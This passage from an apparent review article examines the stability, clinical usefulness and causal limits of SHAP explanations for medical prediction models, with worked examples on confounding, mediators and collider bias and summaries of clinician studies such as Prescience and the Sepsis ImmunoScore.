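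Creatinine ranked 14th by mean absolute SHAP value in the best model and 13th by average importance over the 350 models, but it was among the top seven in 19 of them. Researchers who happened to publish one of those 19 would have presented creatinine as a major predictor of death, with a model almost as accurate as the best one. Much of the top of the ranking was stable, since six of the top seven features by SHAP were also in the top seven on average. The search was designed to find unusual models, so 19 in 350 is not the chance that an ordinary refit would rank creatinine that high. But the result does show that a feature's rank can vary this much without a complicated model.

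*Shapley variable importance cloud for machine learning models* (Ning, Liu and Liu, 2022) extended the method to neural networks, this time with mean absolute SHAP values. The networks predicted 30-day mortality for 46,318 patients admitted through a Singapore emergency department. The whole set of models gave similar results to the single best network, with age, blood pressure and creatinine the most important features across the set.

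### From one hospital to another

Hospitals differ in their patients and in what they test and record. In *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) used 153,821 hospital stays at one US health system to build a boosted tree model that predicts kidney injury over the next 48 hours. They tested the model unchanged at five other systems, where its AUROC for moderate to severe injury ranged from 0.68 to 0.80. They also refitted it to each system's own patients, which at one site raised the AUROC for any kidney injury from 0.71 to 0.83.

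The refitted models relied on partly different features. The survey *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* summarises the result as a loss of accuracy that generally came with large differences in feature importance. Song and colleagues attribute the loss to differences in risk factors between populations. Their comparison of features can't rule out differences in medical practice as a cause, because a test that doctors at one hospital seldom order will rank low there whatever its biological importance.

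Some clinical researchers do report stable explanations. *A machine learning approach to predict treatment response in myofascial pain patients* describes feature importance as "remarkably stable across sites" in 639 patients from outside the original hospital. Mouth opening before treatment was again the top-ranked feature in both of the study's models. External validation of this kind is an easier test of stability than refitting, because it normally applies the same model to new patients.

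### Unstable explanations or unstable models

The main reply to these findings is that SHAP is not at fault. Tree SHAP does not sample feature sets, and its path-dependent form does not sample background patients either, although its values depend on the layout of the trees. If its values change after a refit, they may correctly describe a model that has changed. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) accept this reply in *The Attribution Impossibility*, even though they prove a limit on how stable rankings can be. They write that SHAP computes the correct Shapley values for each model and that the problem comes from explaining a single model.

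Local accuracy makes part of the reply exact. The SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the base value, so

total change in SHAP values = change in prediction − change in base value

If refitting a model raises a patient's predicted risk from 20% to 34% without changing the base value, the patient's SHAP values must rise by a total of 14 percentage points, and an explanation that stayed the same would be wrong. Miller and Blume found wide ranges of predictions for neural networks, so the SHAP values for those predictions must also be unstable, unless the base value moves by the same amount as the prediction.

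But the formula restricts only the total. Suppose two standardised blood tests, a and b, always give equal results, and three refits produce the models 2a, 2b and a + b. For a patient with a value of 1 on both tests, the marginal SHAP values are:

| Model | Prediction | SHAP value of a | SHAP value of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2b | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| a + b | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The three models make the same prediction for every real patient, and each explanation is correct for its own model, but a researcher who asks which test matters will still get three answers. Conditional SHAP values would be 1 for both tests under all three models. If the correlation between the tests were 0.9 instead of 1, the conditional values for this patient would be 1.1 and 0.9 under the first model and 0.9 and 1.1 under the second, a small difference that would still flip the ranking of the tests.

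Caraker and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this instability entirely. They assume that retraining can produce good models that differ in which of two correlated features they rely on more. A ranking that never changes must then misdescribe one of those models, so the only stable and accurate answer is a tie. In boosted trees, whichever feature the first tree happens to use captures most of the signal that the two share. Under simplifying assumptions, its importance exceeds the other's by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), which is about 5 at a correlation of 0.9. In random forests, the factor approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They compare the order of two correlated features to a coin flip, but this holds only when the features are equally useful. Refits agree more often when one feature is clearly better.

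The refitted clinical models give a rough check on how much of the instability in attributions comes from unstable predictions. The ordinary network's predictions differed from the median refit by similar amounts on Framingham (8.8 points) and SUPPORT (9.2 points), but the correlation between the two networks' SHAP values was 0.92 on Framingham and only 0.53 on SUPPORT. Prediction instability alone does not seem to explain this difference, though SUPPORT also has 17 features to Framingham's six. A better test would be to refit one model many times and check whether attributions vary less for patients whose predictions change little. Neither Matijevic and Yau nor Miller and Blume made that comparison.

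If a hospital uses one finished tree model with one fixed background dataset, SHAP will give the same patient the same explanation every time. That consistency is much less reassuring in a paper that fits one model once and then names the leading predictors of an outcome, because readers will take the ranking as a finding about the patients rather than about that particular fit.

### Patients who are nearly alike

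Even with a fixed model and a fixed background, SHAP can give very different explanations for similar patients. In their paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues trained a random forest of 100 fully grown trees to predict heart disease, then used the background-data form of Tree SHAP to explain its predictions for one patient and the 50 most similar ones. Even among patients of the same or nearly the same age, the SHAP value for age was positive for some and negative for others. A doctor who saw only one of these explanations could conclude either that age raised the predicted risk for such patients or that it lowered it.

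Günther and colleagues define an explanation as locally stable if each feature's SHAP value stays within a tolerance ε<sub>j</sub> of the patient's own throughout a region around the patient. Predictions in that region can then differ from the patient's by at most ε<sub>1</sub> + … + ε<sub>d</sub>. With ten features and a tolerance of 0.02 each, the limit is 0.2. If the model's output differs by more than this between the patient and a neighbour, at least one SHAP value must change by more than its tolerance. Fully grown trees produce many such jumps. Günther and colleagues' boosted model, with 100 trees only three splits deep, was steadier, and most patients aged about 43 had SHAP values for age between −0.3 and −0.1.

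The forest example concerns one patient chosen as an illustration, so it shows that signs can reverse but not how often. The neighbours may also be less similar than that word suggests. On one of the paper's cards, the 50 nearest patients are aged 29 to 62 and have cholesterol levels from 157 to 325 mg/dl. Age may reasonably count differently for two 50-year-olds whose cholesterol differs that much.

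Stability makes an explanation more useful. Günther and colleagues first proved that SHAP values alone give no information about the rest of a model if its trees can be of any depth. They later proved that SHAP values do give some information when combined with a guarantee of local stability, provided that the tolerances are small enough. For outputs between 0 and 1, tolerances that add up to less than 0.5 always suffice.

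### Remedies and their costs

For a fixed model, the simplest way to make explanations more stable is to use a larger background dataset. Yuan and colleagues suggest timing a run with 100 background patients to estimate how many the available computing time allows. Where sampling noise remains, Hwang and colleagues recommend explaining each case several times and reporting the range of each feature's values and ranks. This takes more computing time. On the larger credit dataset, one configuration of their test took about 24 hours on a graphics processor to explain 9,000 loan applicants, and five runs take five times as long.

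Repeated explanations of one model can't detect instability that comes from training, so the analyst also has to refit the model. With little extra work, the analyst can then record a feature's rank in each refit and report the range that covers 95% of the ranks. For blood pressure in the Framingham networks, this interval might cover most of the list, which would be more informative than any single rank. Song and colleagues similarly plotted their SHAP values with 95% bootstrap intervals. This approach requires fitting a few hundred models. Matijevic and Yau used 200, and ShapleyVIC uses about 350.

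Averaging over refits gives a steadier ranking. Caraker and colleagues calculate that the number of models needed is about

2.71 × σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the average difference in importance between two features and σ is the standard deviation of that difference from one refit to the next. This leaves about a 5% chance that the average puts the two in the wrong order. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. If it is a tenth of σ, the number is 271, and for two equally important features no number will do, so the analyst should report a tie.

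SHAP values averaged over many models do not describe the one model that a hospital uses, and they may give weight to a feature that model does not use. The hospital can avoid this by using the average of the models' predictions as its risk score. With the same background, the averaged model's SHAP values are exactly the averages of the individual models' values. Matijevic and Yau object that ensembles are hard to interpret because their members use the features differently. But the ensemble has one set of SHAP values, and an interval around them can show how much its members disagree. Their stabilised network needs the same 200 refits. They compared its SHAP values with those of an ordinary network, but not with those of a second stabilised network trained on different patients, so the comparison does not show whether its explanations are more reproducible.

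Grouping correlated features deals directly with credit that moves between substitutes. In the two-blood-test example, the pair gets a SHAP value of 2 under all three models. But the reader no longer learns which test the model uses, which matters if one laboratory feed is faulty. Someone must also decide which features belong together, and a different grouping gives a different ranking.

Miller and Blume suggest choosing the more stable model when two predict about equally well. This often favours logistic regression, which can miss curved effects and interactions. Even logistic regression gave ranges of 26 points when fitted to new samples of 500 patients. Increasing the sample to 5,000 patients cut the range by about two thirds for both logistic regression and the neural network, but a hospital studying a rare outcome may not have that many patients.

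## What SHAP explanations do for clinicians

The main evidence that SHAP helps clinicians comes from a test with five anaesthesiologists, reported by Lundberg, Nair and colleagues in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (2017). The doctors predicted hypoxaemia (low blood oxygen) in recorded operations, with and without Prescience, a warning system that shows the reasons for each risk. They did much better with Prescience. But the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the explanations. Later experiments with other systems have mostly found that explanations change clinicians' opinions and confidence more than their accuracy.

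### The Prescience display

Lundberg and colleagues used records of 53,126 procedures from two hospitals to build and test Prescience, a system of two gradient boosted models that estimate the risk of a patient's blood oxygen saturation falling to 92% or lower. One model estimates this risk before surgery for the whole procedure. The other estimates it during surgery for the next five minutes, using 3,905 features that include monitor readings, ventilator settings, drug doses and words from the notes.

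Nobody could read 3,905 SHAP values during an operation, so Lundberg and colleagues treated all the features from one measurement as a single player and labelled only the largest contributions. To save time, they filled in absent features from 20 typical records. The contributions add up in log-odds, and the display converts them into factors that multiply the odds. In the paper's example, the odds of hypoxaemia in the next five minutes are 2.4 times the typical odds:

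| Contribution | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|
| High BMI | × 1.9 |
| Low tidal volume (gas exhaled per breath) | × 1.4 |
| Normal pulse | × 0.75 |
| All other factors | × 1.2 |
| **Product** | **2.4** |

Purple marks the factors that raise the risk, and green marks those that lower it. The figure of 2.4 is a ratio, so a doctor also needs to know the typical risk to work out the patient's own risk.

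### Five anaesthesiologists

The doctors judged replays of past procedures in a web browser, 198 from before surgery and 523 from moments during it. They gave each one a relative risk, such as 3.4 for 3.4 times the normal risk. Lundberg and colleagues divided the cases into two halves so that no doctor would judge the same case twice. Three doctors had Prescience's help with only the first half, and the other two with only the second.

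The AUC (also called the AUROC) here measures how well a doctor or model ranked the cases that led to hypoxaemia above the others.

| | Doctors alone | Doctors with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| During surgery | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The doctors' improvement was statistically significant in both tasks (P < 0.0001). Lundberg and colleagues calculated these P-values by resampling the cases, not the doctors. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be due to the choice of cases, but five doctors are too few to show how much other anaesthesiologists would improve.

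### No group saw the risk alone

The doctors saw either both the risk and its explanation or neither. Without a third group that saw only the risk, nobody can tell how much the explanation added.

The scores are consistent with doctors moving their estimates towards the model's. With the model's help, they closed about 70% of the gap between their unaided scores and the model's before surgery, and 80% during it, but they did not outscore it. Lundberg and colleagues observe that when a doctor departed from the model's estimate, the change was more likely to be wrong than right. A doctor who copied every risk from the model would have scored 0.83 before surgery and 0.81 during it, better than the average doctor with help. The explanations evidently did not help these doctors spot the model's mistakes well enough to beat it. They may still have helped by persuading doctors to trust an accurate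 number. A group shown the risk without explanations, which the study lacked, could have tested this.

The doctors also lacked some of their usual advantages in the replays, because they saw the electronic record but not the patient or the surgeon's work. In a survey before the test, four anaesthesiologists ranked lung disease and asthma second and fourth among the risk factors they consider before surgery. The hospitals' records captured both poorly, so neither was important in the model. An anaesthesiologist who had examined the patient might know about the asthma, but an explanation of the model could not show it.

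The choice of cases made false alarms look rarer than they would be in practice. About a third of the surgical moments in the test came just before hypoxaemia, and Lundberg and colleagues left out ambiguous ones, such as those where saturation was already drifting below 95%. Suppose a warning system catches 30% of events and wrongly flags 5% of the other moments. If a third of moments precede an event, about three in four warnings are right. If only 1% do, about one in 18 is right, even though the AUC is the same.

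Lundberg and colleagues estimated that Prescience could raise the share of events that anaesthesiologists anticipate from 15% to 30%, or 2.4 million more events a year in the United States. They assumed the 15% figure rather than measuring it. In the preprint, they add that many of these events may be preventable, but in the 2018 journal abstract they make the weaker claim that the events "may benefit from early intervention".

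Lundberg and colleagues also hoped that the explanation would show a doctor when a prediction depended on the doctor's own actions. Prescience predicts what happens under ordinary care, so a low risk may only mean that anaesthesiologists usually step in. The same problem made asthma look protective in the model described at the start. Such a warning would therefore be valuable, but the experiment did not test whether the explanations provide it.

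The preprint calls for prospective trials during live operations, but no such trial of Prescience seems to have followed. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, which searched the literature up to March 2026, found no prospective trial that compared perioperative outcomes between AI with explanations and AI alone.

### A sepsis product that displays SHAP values

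Another system that displays SHAP values, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, has progressed further. The FDA (2024), which regulates medical devices in the United States, authorised it in April 2024. The product, from the Chicago company Prenosis, estimates the risk that a patient with a suspected infection has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. The agency's review, reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, describes a random forest of 1,000 trees that uses up to 22 measurements. The system converts the forest's output into a score from 0 to 100 and one of four risk categories.

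Below the score, the screen lists "Parameters Increasing Risk of Sepsis" and "Parameters Decreasing Risk of Sepsis", sorted by the sign of their SHAP values. For the sample patient, who scores 92, the first list includes a breathing rate of 63 a minute and a systolic blood pressure of 77. The second includes a white blood cell count of 11.5, which is slightly above the usual range. Doctors normally treat a high count as a possible sign of infection, so listing it as decreasing the risk looks like a mistake.

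A negative SHAP value for a count of 11.5 may be correct. The base value is the average score of the training patients, who all had a blood culture because doctors suspected sepsis. Many of them probably had higher counts, so a count of 11.5 could lower the score relative to that average. But the display lists the count under "decreasing risk" without naming the comparison group, and a nurse or doctor could easily compare the patient with a healthy person instead. The FDA's summary warns that the relationship between features and the estimate may be complex and that an abnormal value may contribute little.

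The same screen lists albumin as unavailable. The software estimates a missing albumin value from the other measurements and uses it in the score, so the two lists may not account for the whole prediction.

The product estimates SHAP values by random sampling, with 100 rounds and a fixed seed. The fixed seed makes the values repeatable but not more accurate. The authorisation file also includes a test of their reproducibility, measured by correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement. According to Innolitics, the correlation was above 0.90 for the ten most important features and above 0.75 for the rest, except temperature, which stayed above 0.5. Few of the clinical papers discussed so far report such a test.

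The main clinical evidence for the product concerns the score. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* reports an AUC of 0.81 in patients from hospitals outside the training data. This evidence does not show that patients do better when doctors see the score, let alone the SHAP values. *From sepsis biomarker discovery to regulated in vitro diagnostics* says that the value of such tools depends partly on prospective proof that acting on them improves patient outcomes.

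### Whether clinicians like and understand the values

In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) showed the ImmunoScore screen to 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians, with and without SHAP values. Each participant assessed eight real cases. They interpreted the values correctly in 235 of the 240 assessments, and all 30 preferred the screen with SHAP values. In every assessment, they said the values improved their understanding of how the software reached its result.

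Watson and colleagues provide good evidence that clinicians can learn to read this screen and want to have it. That evidence comes largely from the manufacturer, Prenosis. Updike, Lopez-Espina and colleagues (2026) list Watson and several of Watson's co-authors as Prenosis staff in *Evaluation of an FDA-Authorized AI Biomarker of Sepsis to Predict Mortality*. Watson and colleagues measured understanding and preference, not whether the clinicians made better decisions.

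*A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*, which covers patients with the nerve disease ALS, concludes that clinicians did not understand SHAP values well enough without a spoken explanation. This does not necessarily conflict with the ImmunoScore results, because the ImmunoScore screen sorts its features into two labelled lists, which is simpler than the usual charts.

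Wording and layout can matter as much as the method. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler method, Occlusion-1, among medical students and members of the public. Participants said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for format, and they concluded that people mainly preferred text to charts. In *CHiRPE* (2026), which explains predictions made from clinical text, experts gave higher ratings to SHAP plots grouped by symptom, with a short written summary, than to the standard bar charts of single words.

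Interviews with heart specialists in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* suggest a limited role for SHAP. Most considered it excellent for a quick overview, but many also wanted counterfactual explanations for uncertain or complex cases. These show how the prediction would change if the patient's values were different. Using both makes sense because SHAP values often mislead readers about the effect of changing a feature.

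Clinicians' ratings of SHAP explanations are common and easy to collect. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians at one institution gave SHAP explanations average ratings between 3.6 and 4.6. The researchers warn against treating these ratings as evidence of clinical benefit.

### Whether explanations change decisions

In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour* (npj Digital Medicine), Hur and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with the comparison that the Prescience study lacked. Sixty-three surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products before surgery and could revise them after seeing a system's advice. The advice came in three forms: the result alone, the result with a SHAP plot, and the result with a SHAP plot and a written clinical explanation.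 Hur and colleagues measured the weight of advice, which is 0 if the doctor keeps the original decision and 1 if the doctor fully adopts the recommendation.

| What the doctor saw | Average weight of advice | Final order if the doctor planned 2 units and the system advised 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Result alone | 0.50 | 4.0 units |
| Result and SHAP plot | 0.61 | 4.4 units |
| Result, SHAP plot and clinical explanation | 0.73 | 4.9 units |

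The last column uses an invented case to show the size of the effect. The SHAP plot made doctors follow the advice more closely, and adding a few sentences in clinical language increased the effect by about the same amount again. But the weight of advice measures agreement with the system, so it would rise in the same way if doctors followed bad advice more closely.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors set doses of two drugs for 16 patients each. AI advice changed their prescriptions considerably, but adding a simple display of feature importance did not increase the advice's influence. How useful the doctors found the explanation did not correlate with whether it changed their prescriptions. This weakens the evidence from studies that rely on asking clinicians whether explanations help them.

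Clinicians' accuracy has been harder to improve. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons were right in 82.5% of cases alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map of the image regions behind it. Most of the gain came from the prediction. Of the decisions that surgeons changed after seeing the heat map, 31% were changes for the worse or otherwise incorrect. The experiment tested heat maps of images rather than SHAP values for laboratory results, but a test of SHAP should also measure the effect of the explanation separately from that of the prediction.

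*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* reports the largest test of Shapley explanations, in which 37 analysts, including professional fraud reviewers, made 3,735 case reviews. Each review came with one of eight versions of the Shapley value or with no explanation. The test was mostly outside medicine, though one of the five datasets concerned risks in pregnancy. No version reliably improved accuracy, but conditional Shapley values raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%, and two other versions did so by about 50%.

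The estimated odds of a correct decision ranged from 24% lower to 19% higher than without an explanation, depending on the version, and the margins of error were wide, so modest effects in either direction remain possible. The increase in confidence is more worrying because nothing in the decisions justified it. A confident doctor may be less inclined to repeat a test or ask a colleague. The researchers also found that explanations concentrated on a few features tended to lower confidence, although designers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use.

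### Accepting wrong advice

An explanation would be most useful when the model is wrong, since it might give the clinician a reason to reject the advice. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* tested this with clinicians choosing antidepressants. When the advice was correct, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. Clinicians chose correctly 35.7% of the time without advice, but 26.2% of the time when given wrong advice and an explanation based on the patient's features.

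The explanation may not account for the whole drop of 9.5 points, because the significant comparison was with no advice at all, and wrong advice can mislead people even without an explanation. Still, the result shows that explanations listing the patient's features did not protect clinicians from bad advice.

In a study reported in Orlowska's thesis, clinicians saw predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed, accompanied by SHAP values or one of two other kinds of explanation. They accepted 86% of the predictions, although only half were correct, so they must have accepted at least 36 of every 50 wrong ones. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, a paper from the same project, involved only ten clinicians and cautions against generalising from them. Because there was no comparison with unexplained predictions, the high rate of agreement could reflect trust in the model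 itself.

Explanations helped clinicians in some experiments. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one that deliberately included incorrect recommendations. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at rejecting these and accepting the correct ones. The review identified 11 studies in which clinicians' trust generally matched the system's competence, but three of these also reported problems such as over-reliance or confirmation bias. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that too little trust can also harm patients, because doctors may reject good advice. An explanation that raises trust therefore helps when the model is accurate and does harm when it is poor, unless it also helps doctors tell the two apart.

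### Ghassemi's case for validation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that doctors should not rely on explanations like SHAP's to judge individual predictions. For example, a heat map on a chest X-ray shows which region influenced the model but not what the model detected there, so the doctor has to guess. People tend to assume that the model detected what they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues add that the explanation is itself an approximation that can fail, and the doctor usually has no way to check it.

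They recommend testing the model thoroughly on patients from different places and groups. They still think explanations are useful to developers looking for faults in a model. The hospital monitoring described earlier supports that view, since SHAP values led investigators to a broken data link that they could then confirm.

The heat map problem is less severe for tables of measurements, because each SHAP value belongs to a named feature such as sodium. But a doctor still has to supply the reason sodium matters, and a plausible reason can make a model look better than it is. *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features*, a study of thickened heart muscle, calls the match between its model's SHAP rankings and textbook signs "reassuring", but a model can rank those signs highly and still be inaccurate for many patients.

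Medicine also has a long record of using tools that nobody fully understands. The 2026 anaesthesia review notes that general anaesthetics came into use when their mechanism was poorly understood, and that clinicians act on opaque monitors when there is sufficient evidence of benefit. The review describes the Hypotension Prediction Index, an algorithm used to warn of low blood pressure, as opaque. *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* describes a trial that randomly assigned surgical patients to standard care or to care with an early warning system based on this algorithm. The median time spent with low blood pressure was 8.0 minutes with the system and 32.7 minutes without it. This does not establish that the system reduces deaths or complications, but no published trial of a SHAP explanation offers comparable evidence.

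The best reply is that validation measures average performance, while a doctor has to decide about one patient. If SHAP values show that a high risk score comes mainly from a very low blood pressure reading, a doctor who knows that the cuff had slipped can discount the score. A validation study could not reveal that error. This use of SHAP is sensible and requires only that the values show which inputs drive the score. A trial could plant faulty readings to test whether busy clinicians would notice such errors more often with SHAP values. The experiments with wrong advice give little reason to assume that they would.

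In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) also dispute the view that clinical AI must be explainable. Explanations may still be useful, but this argument removes one reason for adding them to a product before anyone has tested their effect.

### Rudin's case for simple models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to the complex model itself. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation produced afterwards cannot match the model completely, because if it did, it could replace the model. She also argues that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones when the data has meaningful features and analysts have prepared it well. With a simple model, a doctor can read the actual calculation, such as a short list of points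 for age and blood pressure, and add up the score by hand.

SHAP values always add up to the prediction, so they match the model in that respect. But a doctor can't use one set of SHAP values to work out what the model would predict for a slightly different patient, as they could with a points score. Rudin is therefore right that a hospital loses something when it chooses a boosted model, and the remaining question is how much accuracy it gains in return.

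In the Prescience data, boosting was only slightly better than a penalised linear model before surgery but clearly better during surgery, where there were about eight million training examples and many changing measurements. The anaesthesia review also cites several recent studies in which a penalised regression approached or matched the performance of complex models, although according to one of its tables, simple models may lose 5 to 10% of the ability to separate patients.

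*Improved Interpretability Without Performance Reduction in a Sepsis Prediction Risk Score* (2025) offers narrower support. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict sepsis and converted it into a score of whole-number points without losing performance. This shows that rounding a regression can have very little effect on its performance, but not that the regression would have matched a boosted model.

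The preoperative version of Prescience had 3,797 features, and even a linear model with a few hundred of them would be too long to check at the bedside. Rudin's preferred models are much smaller, so a fair comparison has to limit the number of features as well as the type of model, and it has to use the hospital's own data. A developer could compare a ten-item points score with the boosted model on later patients, and use the boosted model only if its extra accuracy justified the less complete explanation.

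## Why SHAP values are not causes of disease

A SHAP value measures how much a variable moved a model's output. If a risk display lists a drug among the factors that raise a patient's predicted risk of death, a doctor can't tell from the SHAP value whether the drug caused the patient's high risk or what would happen if the patient stopped taking it. A model can predict deaths accurately without capturing the drug's effect on the patient. In *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, Ma and Tourani (2020) studied this problem in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables depend on one another. They concluded that a variable's Shapley value does not reflect its causal relationship with the outcome.

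### A drug given to the sickest patients

Imagine a drug that halves mortality, from 40% to 20% in severe cases and from 4% to 2% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 90 of 100 severe patients but only 10 of 100 mild ones. The expected deaths are:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 18 of 90 (20%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Mild | 0.2 of 10 (2%) | 3.6 of 90 (4%) |
| All | 18.2 of 100 (18.2%) | 7.6 of 100 (7.6%) |

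The drug helps both groups, yet treated patients die more than twice as often as untreated ones because most of those treated were already severely ill. A model whose only input is treatment predicts an 18.2% risk of death for treated patients and 7.6% for untreated ones. The base value is 12.9%, so the drug gets a SHAP value of +5.3 percentage points in every treated patient.

The prediction is accurate, and the explanation correctly describes the model. But if the hospital treated the SHAP value as advice and stopped using the drug, expected deaths among the 200 patients would rise from 25.8 to 44. Giving the drug to all 200 would reduce expected deaths to 22.

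For a severely ill patient on the drug, the doctor's three questions have different answers. The drug raised the model's output by 5.3 points, but the severity of the illness caused the high risk, and stopping the drug would raise that risk from 20% to 40%.

Severity is a confounder here because it affects both who gets the drug and who dies, and it makes a good treatment look harmful. The asthma example at the start had a different error, in which good treatment made a dangerous condition look protective.

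### Adding severity to the model

If the hospital records severity, a model can use both features and predict all four death rates correctly. For a severe patient on the drug it predicts 20%, which is 7.1 points above the base value. The drug's share of those 7.1 points depends on how the software fills in absent features:

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Drug added first | 11 − 12.9 = −1.9 | 18.2 − 12.9 = +5.3 |
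| Drug added after severity | 20 − 30 = −10 | 20 − 22 = −2 |
| **SHAP value of the drug** | **−5.95** | **+1.65** |

The marginal calculation combines the drug with severe and mild illness equally often, because half of all patients are severely ill. The conditional calculation uses the patients who got the drug, 90% of whom are severely ill, so it still attributes higher risk to the drug even though the model now contains the right death rates.

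The marginal value has the right sign but is far from the 20 points by which the drug lowers this patient's risk, because it compares the patient with a population in which half already take the drug and half are only mildly ill. Running the model again with the drug switched off gives the correct untreated risk, 40%, but only because severity is the sole confounder in the example and the model includes it. With the treatment-only model, the same test would wrongly show the risk falling from 18.2% to 7.6% when the drug is switched off.

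### Mediators, selection and duplicate features

Measuring more features does not always help. In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) simulated 20,000 hospital patients and trained a boosted tree model to diagnose kidney disease. The model did well on 100,000 new simulated patients, with an AUROC of 0.80 and accurate probabilities. Because Carriero and colleagues had written the simulation's causal rules, they could compare the SHAP plot with those rules.

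| Feature | Role in the simulation | SHAP result |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin prescription | no effect on kidney disease; diabetes causes both | most important feature, raises the prediction |
| Smoking | causes kidney disease by raising blood pressure | least important feature |
| Age | raises the risk | older patients get lower predictions |

Insulin is another case of confounding, since the model had no record of diabetes. A patient who stopped taking insulin because of this plot could be seriously harmed.

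Smoking ranks last because high blood pressure is a mediator, a step on the path from smoking to kidney disease. Once the model includes blood pressure, smoking adds little to the prediction. Its low rank does not mean that quitting is pointless.

The result for age comes from studying only people in hospital. Suppose 20 of 1,000 younger people and 40 of 1,000 older people have kidney disease, and half of those with the disease are in hospital. Another 20 younger people and 192 older people are in hospital for other reasons. Kidney disease then affects 10 of the 30 younger inpatients and 20 of the 212 older ones. Being older doubles the risk in the population but predicts a much lower risk among inpatients. Statisticians call this collider bias, because age and kidney disease both lead to admission.

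Carriero and colleagues conclude that SHAP describes patterns in a model's training data and does not explain why those patterns exist. Their argument also weakens the case for a common use of SHAP, checking whether a model makes medical sense. The reversed effect of age is accurate for hospital patients and improves predictions there, even though it looks like a fault. A simpler model, such as a regression, would not solve the problem. Epidemiologists warn against the "Table 2 fallacy", reading every coefficient in a regression as a causal effect when the analysis supports at most one. The simulation shows that an accurate model can mislead in these ways, but it does not measure how often clinical models do.

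SHAP values can also hide a cause when several features measure it. Liu and Ungar (2021), in *Towards Cotenable and Causal Shapley Feature Explanations*, trained random forests on the health survey that Lundberg and colleagues used for their mortality model. When systolic, diastolic and pulse pressure were separate features, all three ranked below an index of poverty. When Liu and Ungar combined them into one feature, blood pressure ranked above everything except age and sex. They also point out that a diuretic does not lower systolic pressure alone, so the combined feature better matches what a doctor can change. Grouping does not remove confounding, so the combined feature's SHAP value, which measures its effect on the model's output, may still differ from the benefit of lowering blood pressure.

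### The warning from SHAP's own developer

Lundberg himself has warned against causal readings. After moving to Microsoft, he wrote *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights* with Dillon, LaRiviere and two other colleagues for the SHAP software's documentation. They simulate 10,000 customers who may or may not renew a subscription. A boosted model predicts renewal from eight features. Two other variables, how much customers need the product and how many bugs they run into, affect renewal but are missing from the data.

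| Feature | True effect on renewal | Effect suggested by SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | slightly positive | negative |
| Advertising | none | positive |
| Reporting bugs | none | positive |
| Sales calls | positive | positive but too small |
| State of the economy | positive | about right |

Sales staff offer the biggest discounts to customers who seem least interested, just as doctors in the drug example treat the sickest. Customers who need the product use it more, so they find and report more bugs, and they also renew more often. Advertising has no effect, but the company directs it at heavy users and customers with recent upgrades. Because the fitting procedure favours simple models, the model uses advertising as a proxy for those two real causes. Sales calls get too little credit because they affect renewal through the customer's total interactions with the company, which the model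 also includes. The model gets only the economy's effect right, because the economy is unrelated to the other features and to anything unmeasured.

For advertising, Dillon and colleagues recommend a method called double machine learning. It estimates the effect of one chosen feature in three steps:

1. Predict the feature from its possible confounders.
2. Predict the outcome from the same confounders.
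3. Fit a line that relates the errors of the second prediction to the errors of the first.

In the drug example, the confounder is severity. Severe patients have a 90% chance of treatment and a 22% risk of death, and mild patients have a 10% chance and a 3.8% risk. Subtracting these from what happened leaves:

| Patients | Treatment minus expected | Mortality minus expected |
|---|---|---|
| 90 severe, treated | +0.1 | −2 points |
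| 10 severe, untreated | −0.9 | +18 points |
| 10 mild, treated | +0.9 | −1.8 points |
| 90 mild, untreated | −0.1 | +0.2 points |

The best-fitting line through these values has a slope of −11 percentage points. This equals the drug's average effect, because treating everyone instead of no one would cut mortality from 22% to 11%.

In the subscriber data, double machine learning correctly found no evidence that advertising affects renewal (P = 0.85). But it wrongly estimated a large negative effect for discounts, because nobody had recorded how much customers needed the product. Dillon and colleagues say that in such cases only a randomised experiment, or some natural source of randomness, can reveal the effect.

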